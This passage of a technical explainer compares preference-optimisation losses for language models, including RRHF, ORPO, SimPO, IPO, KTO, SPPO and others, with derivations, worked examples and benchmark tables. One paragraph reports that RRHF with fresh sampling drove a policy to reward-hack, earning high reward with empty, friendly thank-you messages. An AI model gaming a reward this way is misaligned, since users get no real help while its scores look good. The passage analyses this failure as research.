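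RRHF's main experiment trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Each prompt had six responses, four sampled from Alpaca and two from the dataset, and a public reward model scored them. PPO trained against the same reward model. Both methods raised Alpaca's average reward from −1.18 to −1.03. Human judges preferred RRHF's responses in 27 comparisons and PPO's in 25, and called 48 a tie. RRHF needed one or two models in memory, while PPO needed four.

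People could rank the responses instead, but every sampled response needs a rank, so in practice a reward model does the ranking. The sampled responses also limit how much reward the trained policy earns. Its average reward was close to that of the best responses in each training set. In one setting, the policy averaged −1.02 and the best responses averaged −0.95. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on the dataset's own pairs, three different starting models all ended at −1.31, against a best-response average of −1.28. They conclude that RRHF learns to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling.

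They also argue that RRHF needs no KL penalty because it samples the responses before training starts. The best evidence is one of their own experiments, which also shows that the argument doesn't extend to sampling during training. When they took fresh samples from the policy every 32 steps, the reward jumped to 0.34, but the policy produced friendly, empty messages of thanks. The perplexity of its text under a small GPT-2 model (higher means less natural) rose from about 15 to 64. The supervised term didn't prevent this, presumably because its target was whichever response the reward model scored highest. Adding a small KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86 and the perplexity to 20. In ordinary RRHF, the fixed set of responses seems to serve the same purpose as this penalty.

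### Plackett-Luce and losses over whole lists

RRHF breaks a ranking into separate pairs. A listwise loss treats the ranking as a single event and asks how probable it was. The usual model for this is Plackett-Luce, with its successive choices of the best remaining response. If response $y_i$ has score $s_i$ and the labeller's order is $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_N$, the probability of that order is

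$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N} e^{s_j}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With three whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has probability 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the whole order has probability 0.49. When the loss is the negative logarithm of this product, its gradient at each stage pushes up the score of the response chosen there and pushes down the remaining scores in proportion to their current shares, so the highest of the remaining scores is pushed down most.

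Preference ranking optimisation (PRO), which Song and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts the average likelihood into this formula and adds the sizes of the reward differences. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \log \frac{e^{g_i a_i}}{e^{g_i a_i} + \sum_{j>i} e^{(r_i - r_j)\, a_j}}, \qquad g_i = \max_{j > i}\,(r_i - r_j),$$

where $a_i$ is short for $a_\theta(x, y_i)$. (Their survey prints the reward difference with the opposite sign, which would make it negative for every worse response.) The gradient on a lower-ranked response carries the factor $r_i - r_j$, so a response that is almost as good as the one above it is hardly pushed down at all. These differences have to come from a reward model, even when people supply the order. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, describe PRO as merging supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so here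 too the restraint on the policy is a supervised term.

LiPO (listwise preference optimisation, 2024) borrows more from learning-to-rank. Its main version sums a logistic loss over all pairs of responses in a list. A pair gets more weight if a learned judge grades the two responses very differently or if one of them is near the top of the policy's current ranking. LiPO scores responses with DPO's log-ratio, so it keeps the reference policy and DPO's implicit restraint on drift.

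### ORPO: supervised training with a penalty

Hong and colleagues began with a problem in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen responses of a dialogue dataset, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses rose. The two kinds of response share a topic and a format, and the supervised loss doesn't penalize the model for making rejected responses more likely.

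Their remedy, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds that penalty to the supervised loss. Let $P_\theta(y) = e^{a_\theta(x,y)}$, which is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The loss is

$$-a_\theta(x, y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l)}\Big), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y) = \frac{P_\theta(y)}{1 - P_\theta(y)}.$$

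In the example above, the averages of −1.5 and −1.25 give $P$ values of 0.22 and 0.29, and odds of 0.29 and 0.40. Hong and colleagues chose odds over probabilities because the log-odds of two responses lie further apart than their log-probabilities. A smaller gap between the responses' probabilities is then enough to lower the loss, so the policy doesn't have to make the rejected response extremely unlikely while it is still learning the task.

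The gradient of the second term multiplies each response's contribution by $1/(1 - P_\theta(y))$. This factor is 1.25 at $P = 0.2$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$, so it gives the most weight to responses that are already likely. Hong and colleagues say the factor is largest when the likelihood is low, but their formula contradicts this. A further weight shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's odds rise relative to the rejected response's.

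ORPO needs labelled pairs but no reward model or reference policy, and it starts from a pre-trained model without a separate supervised stage. Only the supervised term limits drift, and *RainbowPO* (2024) also treats it as the regulariser. This term pulls the policy towards the chosen responses rather than the starting point, which makes sense when the starting point isn't yet an assistant.

ORPO beat PPO in 66% to 86% of comparisons scored by a reward model, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. This is a weak test, because PPO had trained against a smaller reward model than the one used for scoring. On the dialogue data, ORPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters and 71% at 1.3 billion. ORPO also produced less varied answers than DPO on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Five answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80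 with DPO.

### SimPO: average likelihood and a target margin

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, drops the supervised term as well. For each pair, Meng and colleagues minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(c\, a_\theta(x, y_w) - c\, a_\theta(x, y_l) - \gamma\big).$$

They write $\beta$ for the constant $c$, but it only scales the scores, because the loss has no KL penalty. With a target margin of $\gamma$, the preferred answer's average log-probability is meant to exceed the rejected answer's by at least $\gamma / c$. In their main runs, $c$ was 2 or 2.5 and $\gamma$ was between 0.3 and 1.6.

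The gradient has the same form as DPO's, except that each response's gradient is divided by its length and the weight on a pair doesn't use the reference policy. Dividing by length keeps a long response from dominating the update just because it has more tokens. The weight is $\sigma(c\, a_\theta(x, y_l) - c\, a_\theta(x, y_w) + \gamma)$. With $c = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ in the running example, if labellers prefer the 40-token response, the order is already right, but the weight is still 0.62 because the lead of 0.25 per token, scaled by $c$, is only half the target $\gamma$. If they prefer the 20-token response, the weight is 0.82. When the scaled lead reaches $\gamma$, the weight is still 0.5, so training doesn't stop there as it does at the hinge's $\delta$.

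Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, tuning the settings for every method. In the "base" setups, they fine-tuned the model themselves and used ready-made pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by a strong language model. In the "instruct" setups, they started from the developers' released chat model, sampled five responses per prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. The reward model was only needed to label these pairs, not to compute SimPO's loss. The table shows length-corrected win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 questions with its own.

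| Loss | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.4 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

In the fourth setup, Llama 3 base, SimPO scored 22.0 and DPO 18.2. DPO beat the three older ranking losses in every setup, so scoring by likelihood is not enough on its own. Removing length normalisation cut SimPO's score on Mistral base from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead cut the score to 16.8. SimPO training raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 51.1% to 72.4%, and in September 2024 the model ranked first among those under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers.

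SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues say that a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models keep it close, and they report a "reasonably small" KL divergence from the reference. But they measured the divergence on the dataset's chosen responses, and detecting strange text that the policy has started to write would require measuring it on the policy's own responses. They concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with degenerate output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the same risk and suggests that the target margin partly offsets it. Meng and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite, since a larger $\gamma$ lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses and, past a certain point, the quality of the text.

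Drift shows up in skills that the preference data don't cover. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama 3 chat model's score fell from 69% to 51% after SimPO. It fell to 50% after DPO, even though DPO uses a reference policy. The score fell less with losses that include a supervised term, to 67% with SLiC-HF, 66% with RRHF and 65% with ORPO. In a later run with better labels, adding a supervised term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 56% to 64% but lowered its AlpacaEval result from 53.7% to 41.4%. A supervised term doesn't always preserve maths skill, since RRHF lowered Mistral base's GSM8K score from 28% to 5%.

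### The missing link to the RLHF objective

Unlike DPO's log-ratio, the likelihood scores don't come from the RLHF objective, which affects what the losses converge to. Suppose labellers are split evenly between the 20-token and the 40-token response. The ideal DPO policy keeps the two responses' relative odds the same as under the reference. SimPO's loss is lowest when their average log-probabilities per token are equal. If only the longer response's probability changes, its log-probability falls from −50 to −60, and its odds against the shorter one fall by a factor of 22,000, even though labellers had no overall preference.

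Ranking losses without length normalisation are at least partly linked to DPO. A logistic loss on the difference in total log-probability between two responses is DPO with a reference policy that gives every response, up to some maximum length, the same probability. A KL penalty towards such a reference rewards randomness but does nothing to preserve what the supervised model learned.

Defenders of these losses reply that the reference policy is unnecessary and takes too much memory and compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory saved by removing it at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues measured smaller savings, with about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory than a standard DPO implementation. They note that the memory saving disappears if DPO computes the reference log-probabilities separately.

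They also argue that the model generates text without a reference policy, so training should order responses by the likelihood that generation uses. After DPO training, the chosen response had the lower average likelihood in nearly half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also says that SimPO matches the ranking at generation time. That is true for procedures that rank finished candidates by average likelihood, as some forms of beam search do, but ordinary sampling produces responses according to their total likelihood. In the running example, the 40-token response has the better average, yet the policy is nearly 500 million times more likely to produce the 20-token one.

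A good policy also probably doesn't need to rank responses by likelihood. Yuan and colleagues measured how often the response with the higher average likelihood was the one humans preferred. The rate was 62% for their RRHF model and 46%, slightly below chance, for the PPO model, even though the two models' own responses received the same reward.

Meng and colleagues also tested one of SimPO's two changes alone, adding length normalisation to DPO while keeping the reference policy. On Mistral base, this raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0, close to SimPO's 21.5, so most of SimPO's advantage there came from length normalisation. On Mistral instruct, where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8 to 21.7. Lambert lists Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, as a model trained with length-normalised DPO.

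Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Meng and colleagues' results fit this view. When they switched to a better reward model for labelling the Llama 3 pairs, DPO gained 8 points and SimPO, whose constants they also retuned, gained 9. The two methods' scores differed by about 5 points.

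## What happens when the preference model or the type of label changes?

When every label on a pair favours the same response, the ideal DPO policy gives the other response zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced this to the Bradley-Terry model in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The model needs an infinite reward gap to predict that one response always wins, so they designed a loss that avoids the problem.

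Real unanimity is rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer a response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. RLHF starts from the same labels, but Azar and colleagues expect it to be less affected because its reward model underfits in practice. The reward gap therefore stays finite, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

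### IPO: a finite target

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective called ΨPO, which uses preference probabilities in place of rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, then $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ only subtracts a constant from $r(y)$, so the objective is equivalent to the RLHF objective. Using log-odds is a problem because they have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3.

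Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. A response's reward is then its average win rate against $\mu$, written $P(y \succ \mu)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The closed form from the DPO derivation gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

For any two responses, the difference $\Delta$ between their log-ratios should therefore be $\big(P(y \succ \mu) - P(y' \succ \mu)\big)/\beta$, which cannot exceed $1/\beta$.

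A loss could penalise the squared distance from this target, but nobody knows the win rates. The data contain only a label $I$ for each pair, 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues prove that $I/\beta$ can serve as the target instead. This is surprising, because the average label for a pair is $P(y \succ y')$, not a difference of win rates. The substitution works because $\Delta$ splits into one term for each response and both responses are independent draws from $\mu$, so the discrepancies cancel over the whole dataset. Each labelled pair then counts in both orders, with target $1/\beta$ when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second:

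$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big)^2 + \Delta^2\Big] = \big(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

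Suppose response A always beats response B, and both $\mu$ and the reference give each response a probability of 0.5. Against a draw from $\mu$, A wins 75% of the time (always against B, half the time against another copy of A) and B wins 25%. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal policy gives A a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. That is 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.622 at $\beta = 1$, whereas DPO's optimal policy gives A a probability of 1 in both cases.

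IPO also responds less than DPO to ordinary majorities. If a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer A, IPO's $\Delta$ is $(2p - 1)/(2\beta)$. For $p = 0.73$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ is 2.3 with IPO and 10 with DPO, so A's odds rise 10-fold instead of 22,000-fold. Comparing the two methods at the same $\beta$ is therefore misleading.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one, the data contained one label for each pair of three responses, and the labels gave a consistent order. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every $\beta$, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\beta$ was large.

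IPO also has weaknesses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives its solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling distribution. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO's ideal solution doesn't depend on which responses the labellers compared, but IPO's does, because a response's win rate depends on its opponents. IPO's finite target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking of a pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, even at zero IPO loss, the model still gives the rejected response the higher likelihood if the reference favours it by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability. With reference log-probabilities of −80 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one, perfect IPO training at $\beta = 0.1$ only narrows the gap from 30 to 25. *Preference as Reward,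 Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference.

### Other curves and other penalties

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes these losses in one form, $\mathbb{E}[f(u)]$, where $u = \beta\Delta$ is the margin and $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. The table gives $-f'(u)$, which measures how hard the loss pushes a pair apart, for four choices of $f$.

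| Loss | $f(u)$ | Push at $u = 0$ | Push at $u = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | 1 | −5 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - u)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 1 | 0.05 |

Tang and colleagues write the squared loss as $(u - 1)^2$, so their $\beta$ is twice the one used here. They identify the hinge loss with SLiC-HF, although SLiC-HF uses likelihoods as its scores and adds a supervised term.

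Only the squared loss reduces a pair's margin once it passes the target. The exponential loss, like DPO's, has a gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing when a pair's label is unanimous. Tang and colleagues also prove that minimising any of these losses over all policies gives the same result as fitting a reward model with the same $f$ and then solving the RLHF objective exactly, so choosing $f$ amounts to choosing how to fit the reward.

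In a controlled experiment and a summarisation task, the different losses gave similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, but at different values of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is well tuned, the shape of the loss seems to matter much less than the theory of unanimous labels suggests.

Another option is to keep the logistic curve and replace the KL penalty with a different *f*-divergence, as Wang and colleagues did in *f*-DPO in 2023. An *f*-divergence is the average of $\varphi(t)$ over the reference policy's responses, where $t = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1) = 0$. The reward at the optimum is then $\beta \varphi'(t)$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels between two responses, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did, so the loss is DPO's with $\beta\varphi'(t)$ as the score.

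Setting $\varphi(t) = t \log t$ gives the usual KL penalty and DPO. Setting $\varphi(t) = -\log t$ gives the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, and the score becomes $-\beta/t$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response stays at its reference probability, and the pair needs a margin of 3. Under DPO, the rejected response must become about $10^{13}$ times less likely than under the reference, compared with 31 times under the reversed KL. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the choice of divergence as a trade-off between concentrating on a few good responses and covering many.

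The derivation fails if the optimal policy gives any response zero probability. That can't happen if $\varphi'(t)$ falls without limit as $t$ approaches zero. The plain chi-squared penalty doesn't meet this condition. *Generalizing Offline Alignment Theoretical Paradigm with Diverse Divergence Constraints* similarly extends ΨPO to other divergences.

### Wrong labels and ties

Some labels are simply mistakes. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, described in 2023, assumes that each label has a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong:

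$$-(1 - \epsilon) \log \sigma(u) - \epsilon \log \sigma(-u).$$

The weight on a pair is now $\sigma(-u) - \epsilon$, which reaches zero at $u = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this margin $u$ is 2.2, so even a pair with a unanimous label has a finite target. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target $\Delta$ is 22, still more than four times IPO's target of 5.

Although this loss was motivated by noisy labels, it doesn't recover the true preferences from them, and is better seen as a guard against overconfidence. Suppose everyone prefers A but 10% of the labels are wrong, so A wins 90% of the comparisons in the data. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is minimized at a win probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is further from the true value of 1 than the 0.9 in the data.

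Labellers may also have no preference between two responses. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie, and developers often discard such pairs, as the Llama 3 team did. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced it with two older models that do. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. The probability of a win becomes $\sigma(u - \alpha)$, and the loss on a tied pair is, up to a constant,

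$$-\log \sigma(u - \alpha) - \log \sigma(-u - \alpha),$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and its loss also pulls tied pairs towards zero. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which sets $\alpha = \log 3$.

In the translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. The summarization experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. Adding ties to ordinary DPO's training data, with the marginally better member of each labeled as preferred, made the model perform worse but kept it closer to the reference model. Models trained on clear pairs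 and ties with the two new losses performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model.

The DPO model trained only on clear pairs was also overconfident on new tied pairs, giving most of them implied preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, its margins on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. However, no human labelled any of these ties. They were identified using the automatic metric for translation and a DPO model's margins for summarisation.

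### Single responses marked good or bad

Chatbot users often rate a single answer with a thumbs up or down. DPO's derivation doesn't cover this case, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels only between two responses to the same prompt. A loss on single responses needs a substitute for this term.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation in *KTO* (2024). It gives each response a value,

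$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked good,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is marked bad,} \end{cases}$$

and minimises the average of $\lambda_y - v(x, y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for that response's label. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy.

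The RLHF objective gives a reason for this choice of $z_0$. At the optimum, the expected reward for a prompt is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \beta \log Z(x)$, so subtracting $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ from a response's implicit reward leaves its true reward minus the policy's expected reward. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence was 0.32 and the expected reward 1.35. The log-ratios minus 0.32 are −1.35, −0.35 and 0.65, which are the three rewards minus 1.35. KTO therefore compares a response with the policy's typical answer to that prompt. In practice, training uses one rough estimate of $z_0$ for a whole batch, so the correction for any single prompt is inexact.

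The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. If users give nine thumbs down for every thumbs up, setting $\lambda_D = 9\lambda_U$ balances the two groups. *SLIME* (2026) and *MR-Align* (2025) present this flexibility as an advantage of KTO, which *MR-Align* builds on to make reasoning models more factual.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge risky outcomes. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, care less about each further unit of either, and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. KTO's curve has a reference point and flattens on both sides of it, but it doesn't include loss aversion. With equal weights the curve is symmetric, and unequal weights distinguish good labels from bad ones, not losses from gains.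 Raheja and Pochhi therefore overstate the similarity when they say that KTO's asymmetric losses reflect loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky also studied choices between gambles, whereas KTO applies the curve to a log-ratio that labellers never see.

*KTO* reports results as good as or better than those of methods trained on pairs, and suggests that such losses work partly because they reflect human biases. The results don't establish that explanation, since the curve also affects training in a simpler way. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.045 at a distance of 3 in either direction. A good response scored far below the reference point therefore has little influence, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −3 a weight of 0.95. Giving such examples little influence helps if they are mislabeled, but hurts if they are correctly labeled and just hard to learn.

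Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without prospect theory. It trains the implicit reward as an ordinary classifier of good and bad responses:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat{r}_\theta - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \sigma(\delta - \hat{r}_\theta)\big].$$

The inequality $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b) < \sigma(a + b)$ links BCO to DPO. With $a = \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \delta$ and $b = \delta - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)$, it implies that the BCO loss on a good and a bad response is always larger than the DPO loss on the same two as a pair, so lowering the BCO loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is tightest when $\delta$ lies midway between the two scores, so BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average good score and the average bad score. Unlike KTO, BCO gives the largest gradient weight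 to the responses it classifies worst. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* instead rewrites the DPO loss in a form that extends to more types of feedback.

### Preferences that go in circles

All the losses so far give each response a single score, and some preferences don't fit any set of scores. Suppose three labellers rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No rewards can satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, and DPO returns the reference policy.

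IPO's derivation still holds when preferences form a cycle, but its solution depends on one number per response, the win rate against $\mu$. With $\mu$ uniform, all three win rates are 50%, so IPO also returns the reference policy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) nevertheless describes IPO as able to model such preferences.

If both responses in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$ and the DPO loss has a finite minimum, exact DPO and IPO rank responses by their implicit rewards in the same order. At DPO's minimum, each response's predicted win rate against $\mu$ equals its observed win rate, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses where the two methods chose different winners. In their table of preferences, IPO's choice has an average win rate of 0.69 and DPO's has 0.50, so DPO's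 result probably reflects the sampling of labels or the optimisation rather than the loss.

One alternative is to look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and Raheja and Pochhi use it to define Nash learning from human feedback. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. The current policy $\pi_t$ generates several responses to each prompt, and a separate preference model estimates how often each one beats the others. The next policy minimises

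$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\Big[\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

A response becomes more likely if it beats the current policy more than half the time, and less likely if it wins less often than that. Suppose the current policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each. Then C wins 62% of its comparisons, A 50% and B 38%, so C becomes more likely and B less likely. Once C is common, B starts to win, and the policy can keep circling the equilibrium. The convergence guarantee applies to the average of the policies over all rounds, not to the last one. Raheja and Pochhi mention a later method, EGPO, whose final policy does converge.

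Unlike IPO, SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which limits how far the probabilities of both responses in a pair can rise or fall together. SPPO requires fresh samples in every round and a model that can compare responses. IPO can also run on fresh samples, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that this online version is equivalent to Nash-MD, another algorithm for finding an equilibrium.

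### A fault that RLHF and DPO share

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people love dogs and half love cats, "dog" should get half the choices whether or not "feline" is on the list. But a model that assumes IIA and scores the three words equally gives each a third of the choices.

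When labellers choose from more than two responses, the fitted rewards can depend on which responses they are shown. Suppose 60% of people like detailed answers, 40% like short ones, and each person picks at random among the answers of the kind they like. If labellers see two detailed answers and one short one, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. The short answer's fitted reward is therefore higher by $\log(4/3) = 0.29$, although most people wanted detail. With one answer of each kind, the detailed answer's fitted reward is higher by $\log 1.5 = 0.41$, as it should be.

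DPO has the same error because it fits the same choice model, with the implicit reward as the score. Removing reinforcement learning doesn't correct an error that is already in the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.29 multiplies the short answer's odds against each detailed one by about 18.

Xu and colleagues calculate how large a majority must be to overcome this effect in a simple model with two kinds of answer. Suppose a fraction $\zeta$ of the candidate answers is of the popular kind. More than half of people must prefer that kind when labellers see pairs, but the fraction must exceed $(1 + \zeta)/3$ when they see three answers. With $\zeta = 0.8$ and four answers, it must be about 66%. So the more often the language model already writes what most people want, the more likely training is to push it towards the less popular kind.

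Xu and colleagues also tested this on a reward model built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The only prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers and chose one of its own answers about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but in less than 50% when trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. This matches the theory. A single prompt with simulated labellers is a narrow test, although Xu and colleagues say other prompts gave similar results.

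RLHF and DPO avoid this failure when the data consists of pairs, as it does in most preference datasets. Splitting a full ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, also avoids it in this example, because 60% of people would still rank any detailed answer above the short one. But the failure occurs if only the favourite from a list is recorded and paired with each of the others, because the short answer would then beat each detailed one by 40 to 30.

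Losses that score plain likelihood can fail even on pairwise comparisons. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, such a loss can set the odds between any two individual answers of different kinds at 3 to 2. With 10 answers of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the policy then gives the popular kind a total probability of only 13%. Xu and colleagues prove a similar failure for a version of SLiC-HF with a KL penalty, and expect such losses to favour long answers because there are more ways to phrase them. DPO's log-ratio avoids this on pairwise comparisons because the reference policy accounts for how many answers of each kind there are.

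However, Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise labels alone are not enough to identify which groups of labellers hold different preferences. Identifying those groups requires rankings of three or more responses.

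## Can regression on reward scores replace the reinforcement learning step?

A preference label records which response won, but not by how much. Developers who have a reward model, or can check answers automatically as in mathematics, can score any response they generate. They can then keep the reward and replace only the reinforcement learning step, using regression to fit the policy's implicit rewards to the scores.

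### Fitting the gaps between scores

Let $\Delta$ again be the difference between the log-ratios of two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt. The closed form of the optimal policy implies that $r(y) - r(y') = \beta\Delta$ for every pair, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels as it did in DPO. An obvious loss is the squared difference between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\big[\big(r(y) - r(y') - \beta\Delta\big)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\big[\big(R(y) - R(y')\big)^2\big].$$

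Here $\mu$ is the distribution the responses come from, and $R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in the policy-gradient formula. IPO's loss has the same form, but sets the reward gap to ½ for every labelled pair.

The second form of the loss shows that training makes $R$ equal for all responses to a prompt. In the earlier example, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$, the three values of $R$ start at 0, 1 and 2 and all end at 1.027. If the two responses are independent draws from $\mu$, the loss equals the variance of $R$.

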